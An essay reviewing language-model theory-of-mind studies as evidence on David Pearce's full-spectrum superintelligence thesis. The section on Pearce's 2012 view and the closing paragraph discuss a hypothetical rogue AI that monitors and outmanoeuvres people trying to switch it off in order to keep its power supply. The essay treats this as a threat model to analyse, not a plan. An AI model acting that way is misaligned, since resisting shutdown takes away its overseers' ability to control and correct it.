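# What language models' theory-of-mind results show about David Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence thesis

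## Pearce's thesis and why language models bear on it

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher and a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, which promotes the use of technology to improve the human condition. He is best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto for abolishing suffering in all sentient life. "Full-spectrum superintelligence" is Pearce's term for an intelligence that masters both the formal and the subjective properties of mind, including every other being's point of view. He holds that only a conscious being could have it, and that a being with it would not wantonly harm others.

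Pearce set out the idea in 2012, a decade before chatbots built on language models came into wide use. In 2023, those models began to pass psychologists' tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, though unevenly. Because Pearce thinks the models have no experience at all, their results are evidence about whether understanding other minds requires experience and, less directly, about whether such understanding makes an agent kind.

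### The view Pearce opposed

*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) is mostly about genetics. Pearce expects humans to use software to help edit their own genomes, generation after generation, until their descendants are superintelligent. But the chapter appeared in a volume on the "Singularity", the idea that self-improving machines will soon far surpass human intelligence. A good part of the chapter argues against a view common among people who expected this to happen, that intelligence is problem-solving power and can serve any goal.

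The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had founded the transhumanist association with Pearce in 1998, gave the picture a standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can infer what an agent ultimately wants from how intelligent it is.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and have no aim except to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis could hold even if there were moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them to act, because an agent might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp those facts.

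Pearce would say that an agent with such a gap is not superintelligent. This is partly a dispute over a word. Bostrom could stop using the word and still worry about any system powerful enough to exert a strong influence on the world. So Pearce also needs to argue that the missing faculty makes the machine less powerful, and he does. This is the part of his view that people can check by watching what real machines do.

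### What a full-spectrum mind must do

Pearce's alternative starts from a list. A full-spectrum superintelligence, on his account, would have:

1. the ability to join separately processed features into unified experience, and so to run a live simulation of the world around it;
2. a self, or some working equivalent of a person, to which the intelligence belongs;
3. a "mind-reading" faculty, meaning the ability to take other beings' perspectives;
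4. a measure of what is important and what is trivial;
5. the ability to reason within many kinds of consciousness, such as dreaming, echolocation and drug-induced states;
6. the rule-following, mathematical and verbal intelligence that IQ tests score.

Pearce calls the list provisional and incomplete. He grants that faster computers will speed up the kind of intelligence that IQ tests measure, but finds the outlook for everything else on the list "murkier". He labels IQ-type intelligence "autistic" and "mind-blind", borrowing from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who held that autistic people lack an understanding of other minds or are slow to develop one. Many researchers now dispute that theory. Pearce uses it as an analogy for what he thinks computers lack, and his argument about computers doesn't depend on it.

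The mind-reading faculty matters most here. Psychologists call the ordinary human version theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. These attributions can nest, as when Ben thinks that Ann thinks it is raining. Philosophers call this nesting higher-order intentionality. Pearce gives an example with four levels (he believes that she hopes that they fear that he wants something), and in his talk slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* he says that some human situations demand five or six.

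Pearce credits this skill, together with grammar, with making humans the dominant species. He therefore thinks an intelligence test for a social animal is a bad one if it leaves out social understanding. In the slides he raises the objection that "empathetic intelligence" is just the personality trait of agreeableness, and replies that keeping track of deeply nested attitudes is hard cognitive work. That seems right, and he supplies some awkward evidence for it himself when he notes that a partial, selective understanding of other people also makes for better interrogators and torturers. Human mind-reading evolved to serve the mind-reader's own genes, whereas a full-spectrum mind, as Pearce imagines it, would take every perspective impartially.

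### Formal and subjective properties

Pearce's argument depends on distinguishing two ways of understanding someone's perspective: understanding the formal properties of their mind and understanding its subjective properties. He gives examples rather than a strict definition. Roughly, the formal properties are the mind's structure, meaning what it believes, what follows from those beliefs and what it will do next. The subjective properties are what its colours, pains and moods are like for the person who has them.

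Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, uses chess to illustrate the difference. Someone with the written notation of a Garry Kasparov game can replay every move but knows nothing about the texture of the pieces, or even whether they had any, since Kasparov may have played online.

Pearce gives a closer example, a person blind from birth who reasons flawlessly and has a device that turns images into sound. This person still does not know what seeing is like, and reasoning harder will not help, because no mistake in reasoning caused the ignorance. The person lacks one kind of phenomenal experience. Phenomenal experience, which writers on the subject also call sentience or consciousness, is what it is like, from the inside, to feel, see or suffer something. The philosopher Susan Schneider gives a similar definition in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, where asking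 whether a system is conscious means asking whether it feels like something from the inside to be that system.

Pain has a special place in Pearce's argument because he thinks agony matters by its very nature, so that "I'm in agony, but the agony doesn't matter" barely makes sense. On his view, anyone who thinks another person's agony doesn't matter has failed to represent it adequately. He considers such facts as much a part of nature as the second law of thermodynamics, and thinks no superintelligence could be ignorant of either. He contrasts a full-spectrum superintelligence with a powerful machine that has no subjective experience and only follows a formal goal. Its programmers might set it to fill the universe with bliss or with misery, and it would not understand the difference.

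### Two claims

Two separate claims come out of this.

The *experience claim* is that empathetic understanding of other minds requires phenomenal experience. Pearce's bluntest wording of it comes from the 2020 paper: "Sentience is literally inconceivable to a digital zombie." (A zombie, in philosophers' usage, is something that may behave as if it had experience and has none.)

The *motivation claim* is that a being with full empathetic understanding of others will be moved to treat them well. In the 2012 chapter, Pearce summarizes it as "Full-spectrum intelligence is friendly intelligence."

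One can accept either claim and reject the other. Perhaps only a creature with feelings can understand feelings, but some such creatures understand their victims perfectly and still harm them. Or perhaps a machine with no experience could understand people completely, and that understanding would make it gentle.

Pearce's claim about motivation is also narrower than the slogan. He says a full-spectrum superintelligence could not hurt anyone wantonly, but he denies that it would be friendly to humans in particular, and he doubts that a benevolent one would want meat-eating primates to continue in their present form. In his view, it might turn a person's matter and energy into something more blissful. His model for such a mind is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a sensation when they see someone else touched or hurt.

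The experience claim has a modest reading and an ambitious one. The modest reading is that something without experience cannot know what pain is like, and it is hard to see how a test score could settle that. The ambitious reading is that something without experience also cannot work out what people believe, want and will do, or at least not well enough to compete with them. In 2012 Pearce argued for the ambitious reading too, and proposed a mechanism to explain it.

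### What Pearce said about machines in 2012

According to Pearce, an animal experiences only a simulation of its surroundings, which its brain runs a few dozen milliseconds behind events. The animal takes this simulation to be the world. Pearce calls the ability to run it the bedrock of intelligent agency.

A simulation of this kind needs phenomenal binding, the joining of separately processed features into one unified experience had by one subject. When a red ball rolls across a lawn, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, edges and motion, but the onlooker sees one rolling red ball on a lawn. Brain injuries can disrupt binding. People with akinetopsia cannot see motion, and people with simultanagnosia can take in only one object at a time. Scientists have no agreed explanation of how binding works. Pearce doubts that separate neurons, as conventional neuroscience describes them,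 could ever produce it. He argues that the population of China would not become a single mind however well its members communicated, and he sees no reason why a population of neurons would. His own explanation appeals to quantum physics, which he acknowledges is not a mainstream view. He therefore thinks that the separate operations of a classical computer, meaning an ordinary digital computer rather than a quantum one, never add up to a subject who experiences anything.

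In Pearce's account, mind-reading depends on the world-simulation. The simulated world contains simulated people, and the simulator understands their perspectives partly by simulating those too. Pearce describes the skill as "parasitic on the neural wetware" that generates the simulated world. If he is right, a computer without the world-simulation lacks the foundation for mind-reading.

Pearce argues that a classical computer could predict human behaviour only from crude regularities. He uses two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to explain why. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means predicting its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, which Pearce says classical computers cannot do. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting behaviour from the laws of physics, and for a human being that calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.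 Regularities are enough to predict, without a theory of mind, that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today, and analysts with powerful computers can use them to forecast stock markets, though fallibly. But Pearce adds that people are often hard to predict even in principle, because making a prediction can change the behaviour it was about.

Pearce concludes that a rogue classical AI would be vulnerable to ordinary human trickery, or "the low cunning of Machiavellian apes". His example in the 2020 paper is a person who dislikes the machine and switches it off at the mains. To prevent this, the machine would have to monitor such people, defeat their plans and persuade others, in real time, to protect its power supply. Pearce grants that a machine able to do all this might threaten life on Earth, but he thinks no algorithm could predict people's actions well enough, because the computation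 is intractable. He sees a greater danger in competitive male humans, with AI as their newest weapon.

The printed chapter also contains a "strong prediction" that classical computers will never be conscious in any non-trivial way, nor run software smart enough to understand its own ignorance. That sentence is missing from Pearce's web version of the essay, but in the 2020 paper he repeats the prediction about consciousness and explicitly applies it to neural networks as well as conventional programs.

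Pearce's low opinion of the machines of the day was not unusual. The best-known AI system of 2012 was Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, who wrote the commentary printed with Pearce's chapter, was also unimpressed by it. He objected to Pearce's faith in a sudden biological leap forward but did not challenge the argument about mind-reading.

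Pearce is less certain than his most confident passages suggest. Directly after the remark about Machiavellian apes, he concedes that the argument "isn't decisive". He says people might program AI systems or train neural networks to manipulate others, and he warns against underestimating the risk. He thinks it "probably safest to be agnostic" about whether autonomous machines will ever match human mind-reading in most open-ended settings, since nobody understands how conscious minds are possible at all. In the later paper, he also distinguishes whether a digital computer could reproduce a mind's outward behaviour from whether it could reproduce its experience. He says it could not reproduce the experience, but claims only that one may suspect, on theoretical grounds, that the full range of behaviour will resist digital emulation.

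So a machine that was good at reading minds would count against Pearce's expectation, but it would not flatly contradict him, because he stated that expectation with reservations. It would count more heavily against the mechanism, because if mind-reading depends on conscious world-simulation, a machine without consciousness should not be good at it. Pearce's doubts concerned open-ended situations involving people, so success on well-defined puzzles would be only weak evidence against them.

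### Sally, Anne and the language model

Psychologists have had a simple test of theory of mind since the 1980s. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original format in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith turned it into a story about two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

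Sally will look in the basket. Most children younger than about four wrongly say "the box", which is where the marble is rather than where Sally thinks it is. This is a false-belief task, in which the test-taker must predict what someone will think or do when that person believes something the test-taker knows is untrue. The belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly just by naming its location, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the child had considered Sally's mind. Experimenters can also ask where Anne expects Sally to look, which adds the nesting that Pearce includes in his mind-reading criterion.

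This is a fairly good test of Pearce's view because it comes from the research tradition he draws on. When he calls computers and IQ tests "mind-blind", he is using Baron-Cohen's vocabulary, and the Sally and Anne story was one of Baron-Cohen's main pieces of evidence for mind-blindness in people. The test is limited as evidence about the experience claim, because someone can answer "the basket" without knowing what it is like to be Sally. The answer depends only on her belief and the behaviour that follows from it, both of which fall on the formal side of Pearce's distinction.

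A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of simple numerical units with adjustable connections. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the connections so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The network writes whole passages by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, which produces a chatbot such as ChatGPT. They do not need to program in a theory of mind, but the training text includes novels, advice columns and reports of quarrels, where the next word often depends on what somebody believes or mistakenly believes.

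Pearce's 2012 list of fallbacks hardly covers language models, which do not calculate the physics of anybody's brain. They do learn regularities, but these go far beyond Fred's trips to the bus stop, because the text they learn from is written largely by people describing and explaining one another. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning from such text can give a machine something that works like the intentional stance.

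The experiments bear less directly on the motivation claim. Pearce defines full-spectrum superintelligence in a way that excludes anything without experience. If a language model understood people well but treated them badly, he could say that it never had the kind of understanding he meant, and he would have to say the same of a model that treated them well.

The evidence on the experience claim is more direct, provided that the models lack experience. Not everyone agrees that machines must lack it. According to *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers in 2023 put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, and a team that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found no obvious technological barriers to building it. Schneider sees no reason to think that systems like ChatGPT or Gemini are conscious. Someone who thinks that a language model might be conscious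 can explain its success with Sally and Anne by saying that it may have the experience that supposedly makes understanding possible. Pearce, however, has to accept that the model succeeds without any experience. His argument from binding excludes experience from every classical computer, however the machine behaves, and his 2024 slides, *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, place language models by name in the "zombie realm".

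## How well language models answer questions about false beliefs

Pearce expected classical computers to predict people only from crude regularities, such as Fred's daily walk to the bus stop. The first widely discussed evidence that they could do more came in early 2023, in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* by Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski. He gave several models forty false-belief tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, solved 90% of them, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that a theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

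Kosinski had revised the preprint six times by November 2024. The published paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), reports lower scores, with GPT-3.5 solving 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solving 75%. GPT-3.5's score fell because Kosinski had made the test much harder to pass by chance, not because the model had become worse at reading stories.

### Sixteen answers per task

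Half of the forty tasks follow the plot of Sally and Anne. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The other half involve a container with a misleading label. In Kosinski's example, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and does not look inside.

The model then has to complete two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of something. The right word is "popcorn", and choosing it shows that the model has followed the story. In the second, Sam phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something, and the right word is "chocolate". Kosinski ran each sentence 1,000 times, and GPT-4 gave the right word every time.

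A model could do this without taking Sam into account, by repeating the label whenever a sentence is about someone's beliefs. Kosinski therefore wrote three more versions in which Sam is not mistaken. In one she looks inside the bag, in another the label is correct, and in the third a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. He then added a copy of each of the four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories has two sentences to complete, and a model gets credit for the task only if it completes all sixteen correctly.

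GPT-4 solved thirty of the forty tasks, far more than guessing would explain. A model that picked between "popcorn" and "chocolate" at random would have a (1/2)¹⁶ chance, or 1 in 65,536, of solving any one task, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of solving at least one of the forty. A model that always answered correctly about the bag's contents and guessed only on the questions about Sam would need eight correct guesses per task, a chance of 1 in 256. On average, it would solve fewer than 0.2 of the forty tasks.

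Simple rules do no better than coins. The table sets out what three of them would produce for the sentence about Sam's phone call.

| Story | Correct word | "Repeat the label" | "Name the real contents" | "Assume Sam is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, bag stays closed | chocolate | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate |
| Wrong label, Sam looks inside | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate |
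| Correct label | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate |
| Wrong label, cousin tells Sam | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate |

A model that always names the real contents would get three of these four right, three of the four in the swapped stories, and all eight of the comprehension sentences. It would still score zero, despite answering fourteen of the sixteen correctly.

This strictness explains most of the gap between the preprint and the published paper. According to Kosinski, GPT-3.5's score on the 40 tasks fell from 90% to 60% when he reworded the stories to remove unintended clues, and then to 20% when he added the stories in which the character is right. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75% after both changes. GPT-3.5 had evidently passed many of the earlier tasks by defaulting to answers in which the character is wrong.

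The strict scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model got each answer right 90% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all sixteen answers in a task right about 19% of the time, close to GPT-3.5's score. At 98% per answer, it would solve about 72% of the tasks, close to GPT-4's score. Real mistakes bunch together, so these figures only illustrate how a modest difference in reliability could produce a large difference in score. Kosinski uses a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children to put GPT-4 level with six-year-olds, but the comparison is rather loose because experimenters usually score children more leniently.

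Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the opening sentence, which mentions only a bag filled with popcorn, the model predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. This prediction began to shift towards chocolate when the false label appeared, and it settled there once the story made clear that Sam had not looked inside. Throughout, the model predicted that Sam would see popcorn if she opened the bag. Its predictions about Sam's belief and the bag's contents therefore diverged at the correct point in the story.

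### The transparent bag

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded to the first preprint in the month it appeared with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023). He changed the popcorn story so that the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam still reads the label, but it shouldn't matter now because she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability of completing a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag.

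The model's answers were also inconsistent. When asked to finish a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, it favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman had reported chocolate for that sentence too in an earlier version of his paper, but later traced the error to an extra space he had typed before "Sam finds the bag". An extra space would not change the answer of anyone who had worked out what Sam could see.

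Ullman tried seven other changes, and GPT-3.5 got all of them wrong:

- Sam cannot read, yet the model gave a 98% probability to her believing the label.
- A friend whom Sam trusts has told her to ignore the label, and the probability of "chocolate" was 97%.
- Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the false label herself, and the model still put "chocolate" at 87%.
- In the story of the cat, Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat to the box. The model put a 99% probability on Mark thinking that the cat was in the basket.

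The other three gave John a way to see or hear where the cat had gone. The question about Mark is the most informative because it adds nothing difficult. A model that had learned only that people in these stories look in the wrong place would make the same mistake.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a good average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 but cannot do 213 × 261, we should conclude that it has memorised a table, not that it is 99% successful at multiplication. Kosinski replied that a few hand-picked failures don't show how often a model fails and cannot prove that it lacks an ability. He added that a model might fail the transparent bag task because it doesn't understand transparency, just as poor children once failed an intelligence test item because they did not know what a regatta was.

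Ullman was right about GPT-3.5, and Kosinski's own revised figures are the best evidence. The stories in which Sam looks inside the bag or hears from her cousin closely resemble Ullman's, and they lowered GPT-3.5's score to 20%. But GPT-4 mostly passed them. In the story where Sam has looked in the bag, it predicted that she would report popcorn in 88.5% of runs. In the other 11.5%, it still seems to have made GPT-3.5's mistake.

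Later work also partly supported Kosinski's guess about transparency. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story in small steps to find where models go wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in their review of the field, *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that many of the errors disappear when the story states this explicitly. They connect the errors to the fact that a model trained on text has never seen a transparent bag.

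Pearce might welcome that explanation because it resembles his example of the person blind from birth. But one sentence was enough to supply the missing knowledge. The blind person can also learn from a sentence that plastic is see-through, and then correctly predict what Sam will believe without knowing what seeing is like.

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone who has a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving alterations of this kind to GPT models, which did badly, and to 757 people, who failed on half of them. The human failures don't make the models' answers correct, but they do weaken the inference from failing an altered story to having no theory of mind, since nobody would draw that conclusion about the 757 people. Some of the stories are also less clear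 than they seem. In Ullman's story about Mark, for instance, a sentence states that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away, which is odd because one of them had moved the cat.

### Hints, irony and faux pas

Strachan and colleagues ran the altered stories as a side experiment. Their main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five kinds of test. Besides false beliefs, the tests covered irony, hints (a guest who remarks that the room is hot may want a window open), "strange stories" involving lies and misunderstandings, and faux pas. Each model took each test fifteen times in separate chats. About 250 people took these tests, roughly fifty per test, and the whole project had 1,907 participants.

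People and models both scored close to the maximum on false-belief questions. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but clearly worse on faux pas. GPT-3.5 got almost none of the faux pas questions right.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just bought and hung new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. To recognise this as a faux pas, a reader has to see that Jill will feel hurt and that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. The GPT models correctly identified that Jill would feel hurt. But when the experimenters asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, the models typically replied that the story did not give enough information to tell. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew.

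Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, they might come up with several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or they might infer the right answer but not commit to it. To test these explanations, the researchers reworded the question to ask whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly.

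In every one of these stories the speaker really is ignorant, so a model that always chose "didn't know" would get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither, and gave them to the models and to 900 more people. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction between versions, as people's did. It also said much more often than people did that it couldn't tell. In the neutral version it did so in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

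LLaMA2-70B's results show why the extra experiment was needed. The model had scored higher than people on the original faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one of its fifteen runs. On the new stories, its answers did not differ between cases where the speaker seemed to know and cases with no evidence either way. It also answered in every case that somebody had said something they shouldn't have. Its high scores on the original test probably came only from a tendency to attribute ignorance.

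Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution came from training intended to stop it from making things up. If so, that training explains why GPT-4 scored lower than a model that was worse at inferring Lisa's state of mind.

They also point out that false-belief tasks may be easier for a machine for a reason unrelated to insight. A child who knows that the marble is in the box has to hold that knowledge back to answer "the basket". A language model has no body and no viewpoint in the scene, so it may have much less to hold back. That makes a pass less impressive in a machine than in a four-year-old. It is also a difficulty for Pearce's thesis, because having one's own conscious picture of the world would be a handicap on these tasks.

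### Up to the sixth order

The Sally and Anne story requires working out what one character believes, whereas Pearce says that some human situations require five or six levels of nested attitudes. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) tested models on that range in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They count the reader's own belief as the first order, so working out what Ann thinks is second-order, and what Ann thinks Ben wants is third-order. Pearce's example of four nested attitudes is fifth-order on this count.

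Street and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each involving three to five people. For each story they wrote ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think or feel, two at each order from the second to the sixth, and ten statements about plain facts of matching complexity. They recruited 29,259 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom judged one statement. They did not publish the test, so that developers could not train models on it.

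The figures below are the percentages of correct answers to the statements about minds, where guessing would score 50. Flan-PaLM is a Google model further trained to follow instructions.

| Order | GPT-3.5 | Flan-PaLM | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 52 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 57 | 79 | 73 | 82 |
| 5 | 59 | 77 | 82 | 98 |
| 6 | 41 | 71 | 93 | 82 |
| All | 52 | 84 | 89 | 90 |

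Street and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and adults at the sixth order, where GPT-4 scored 93% and adults 82%. Their statistics therefore don't support the paper's headline finding that GPT-4 surpasses adults at that order. The two differed significantly only at the fifth order, where adults did better.

Street and colleagues used the answer most people gave to each statement, so that they had one human answer to compare with each model's. The human score of 90% is therefore the share of statements that the majority got right. A typical person probably scored lower, because the majority can be right about a statement that many individuals got wrong.

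The scores also don't fall steadily as the nesting gets deeper, as they should if depth made the questions hard. GPT-4 is worst at the fourth order, and people are nearly perfect at the fifth. Street and colleagues speculate that people use a separate mental process at the fifth order, and that GPT-4 may have learned the pattern from human writing. A simpler possibility is that each order has only fourteen statements, so two or three confusing ones could move a score by fifteen or twenty points.

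Even with these reservations, the result counts against the view that deep nesting is beyond a classical computer. GPT-4 was about as good as a group of adults at tracking five or six levels, the number Pearce himself had named, in a story it had never seen. It had the story in front of it and only had to answer "true" or "false", so the test demanded much less than following a family quarrel as it happens.

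### Memory, word patterns or something more general

By 2025 even sceptics accepted that language models could pass tests designed for people. Ullman, who devised the transparent-bag test, says so with Hu and Sosa in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which reviews the studies. Researchers still disagreed about why the models pass.

The simplest suspicion is that the questions were in the models' training data. Training text collected from the internet must include many published variants of the Sally and Anne test, often with the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and Keller and Eisenmann relay the criticism that it inflated the scores in the study by Strachan and colleagues.

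Literal contamination, where the test items themselves appear in the training data, cannot explain much of the models' success. Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write the original stories in August 2021, and the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would not have included them. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for every test they took from the literature, and GPT-4 did as well on these as on the old ones. Street and colleagues never released their test items. Keller and Eisenmann also describe a test that another group built from scratch, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. That is a real shortfall, but a model that could only repeat memorized answers would have scored far lower.

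A model might instead have memorised the plot, in which somebody looks for something in the wrong place. That plot is still recognisable when the cat is changed to a violin and the basket to a wardrobe. GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark fits this explanation very well, but GPT-4's results on Kosinski's controls do not, because a model relying on a memorised plot would give the same wrong-place answer in all the stories where the character knows the truth.

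In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) raise two further possibilities. The first is that developers may have deliberately trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, which would explain the sudden jump in scores. If so, the models should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for example when a container is transparent. The second is that the models may only recognise patterns in text written by people who do have a theory of mind. To distinguish this from an actual theory of mind, the letter proposes tasks with a radically different structure, because changing the names and objects in an old plot is not enough.

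The proposed test doesn't reliably show deliberate training, because a model whose training data happened to include the Sally and Anne story many times would make the same mistake with the transparent container. Models may have learned from patterns in human text, but children also learn about minds partly by listening to people who already understand them, as Kosinski points out. Where a model got its ability matters less for Pearce's argument than how widely the ability generalizes. If it works only on familiar kinds of story, "crude regularities" is a fair description. If it extends to new kinds of situation, a machine has learned to do something that Pearce attributed to conscious world-simulation, even if it learned from human writing.

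Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues tried to measure how well models can learn to answer such questions from exposure to language. For *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor et al., 2026), they tested 41 models that anyone can download and inspect. They used twelve scenarios like the one with the cat, each in sixteen versions, half with the character present when the object moves and half with the character absent. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each location as the last word of a sentence such as "John looks for the book in the…".

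In 14 of the 41 models, the character's presence or absence reliably shifted the odds, always in the right direction. The best models picked the right location 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The 613 people who had read the same stories were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. If that trend continued, a model ten times the size of the best one would roughly match people, but a linear trend fitted to small models is weak evidence for this.

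People are more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the sentence begins "John thinks the book is in the…" than when it begins "John looks for the book in the…", presumably because writers often use "thinks" when somebody is mistaken. The models show the same bias, and the size of the effect in people is almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Word patterns are therefore enough to explain this bias, but not the effect of whether John saw the book move, because people responded to that far more strongly than any of the 41 models did.

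Trott and colleagues take this as a hint that human reasoning about beliefs draws on something besides language, perhaps social interaction or innate biology. Pearce would add consciousness to the list, and the data don't rule it out. But the study deliberately omitted closed commercial models because their makers don't disclose how they train them. The best performer had 13 billion adjustable connections, a small fraction of what the largest systems have. Trott and colleagues say state-of-the-art models would plausibly do better, so the gap they found applies to fairly small models.

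### Newer models and harder tests

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The 8,513 questions covered 46 kinds of task, including some from the psychological literature and some the researchers devised. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The oldest models, from the Llama-2 family, scored around 50%, and the best, which included GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%.

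Classic tests such as the Sally-Anne test no longer reveal much about models like these. For most questions of the types already used in earlier collections, at least 90% of the models answered correctly. At a workshop in January 2026, the Oxford psychologist Geoff Bird urged computer scientists to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*).

The new material in CogToM is harder, and scores on it vary widely by type of question. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language. Scores were about 15% lower on questions about what one character believes that another believes than on questions about a single character's beliefs. The median score was about 20% on questions about perception, which ask what another person can see from where they are.

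That is worse than guessing, which should have scored near 25%, so something beyond a lack of the relevant skill must have led the models to the wrong option. They very possibly answered as if the other person could see what the story described. As with the transparent bag, the models got the facts of the scene right but a character's view of them wrong.

Testing a current model on Ullman's own stories can't settle whether the failures Ullman found persist, because the transparent-bag story has been public since February 2023 and a model that trained on it could pass without showing what it understands. Ullman foresaw this problem, so he declined to publish a systematic set of variations and apologised in a footnote for the eight he had already published. New tasks that require the same skill are better evidence, and CogToM's perception questions are the closest available. Judging by those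 questions, models from 2025 still had the weakness.

Tong and colleagues required every model to answer immediately with a single letter, so none could reason through the scene in writing first. Recent models often perform best when they can, and written reasoning should help with picturing a room from someone else's position. However, GPT-5.1 drafted many of the questions it later answered, and the team revised or discarded items where its answer differed from the human annotators'. This probably raised GPT-5.1's score a little.

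The models' low scores on perception are roughly what Pearce should have predicted, since a machine without the world-simulation he describes might well fail to work out what is visible from across a room. But the models did best on emotions, and he should have predicted low scores there too, because in his account emotions are even further out of a computer's reach.

All of these tests put the model in the position of a reader, whereas *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) made it a player in two games. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does well by anticipating the employer, which was a program that took the employee's expectations into account. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, 0.533 points per round compared with 0.545.

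The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels of sophistication. The simplest did not model its opponent's reasoning, and the most sophisticated reasoned about what its opponent expected it to do. People's scores fell as the programs became more sophisticated. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three, and its margin grew with the difficulty. Sohail and colleagues also used the sequence of moves to estimate how deeply each player assumed its opponent was reasoning. GPT-5's assumptions were more accurate than people's.

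These games avoid some of the trouble with stories, because a model can't have memorized the answer to a match that hasn't been played. But in one respect they are further from mind-reading than the Sally-Anne story, because the opponents were algorithms with fixed rules and had no beliefs to read. GPT-5 did better than people at working out an opponent's strategy that adapted to the player's own, in a game that allows three moves. Pearce's doubts were about open-ended dealings with human beings.

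Other models did much worse in the employer game. By default, GPT-4.1 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek chose to work in fewer than 5% of rounds, almost regardless of what the employer did. When Sohail and colleagues told the models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, both earned much more, as did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4.1 earned as much as people did. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. The other two seem to have gained mainly because they stopped making the same choice every time.

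## Whether models use what they infer about other minds

The employer game suggests that a model can predict others well without dealing with them well, and Pearce's argument about rogue machines depends on the second ability. A machine that correctly infers that somebody means to switch it off is no safer unless the inference changes what it does.

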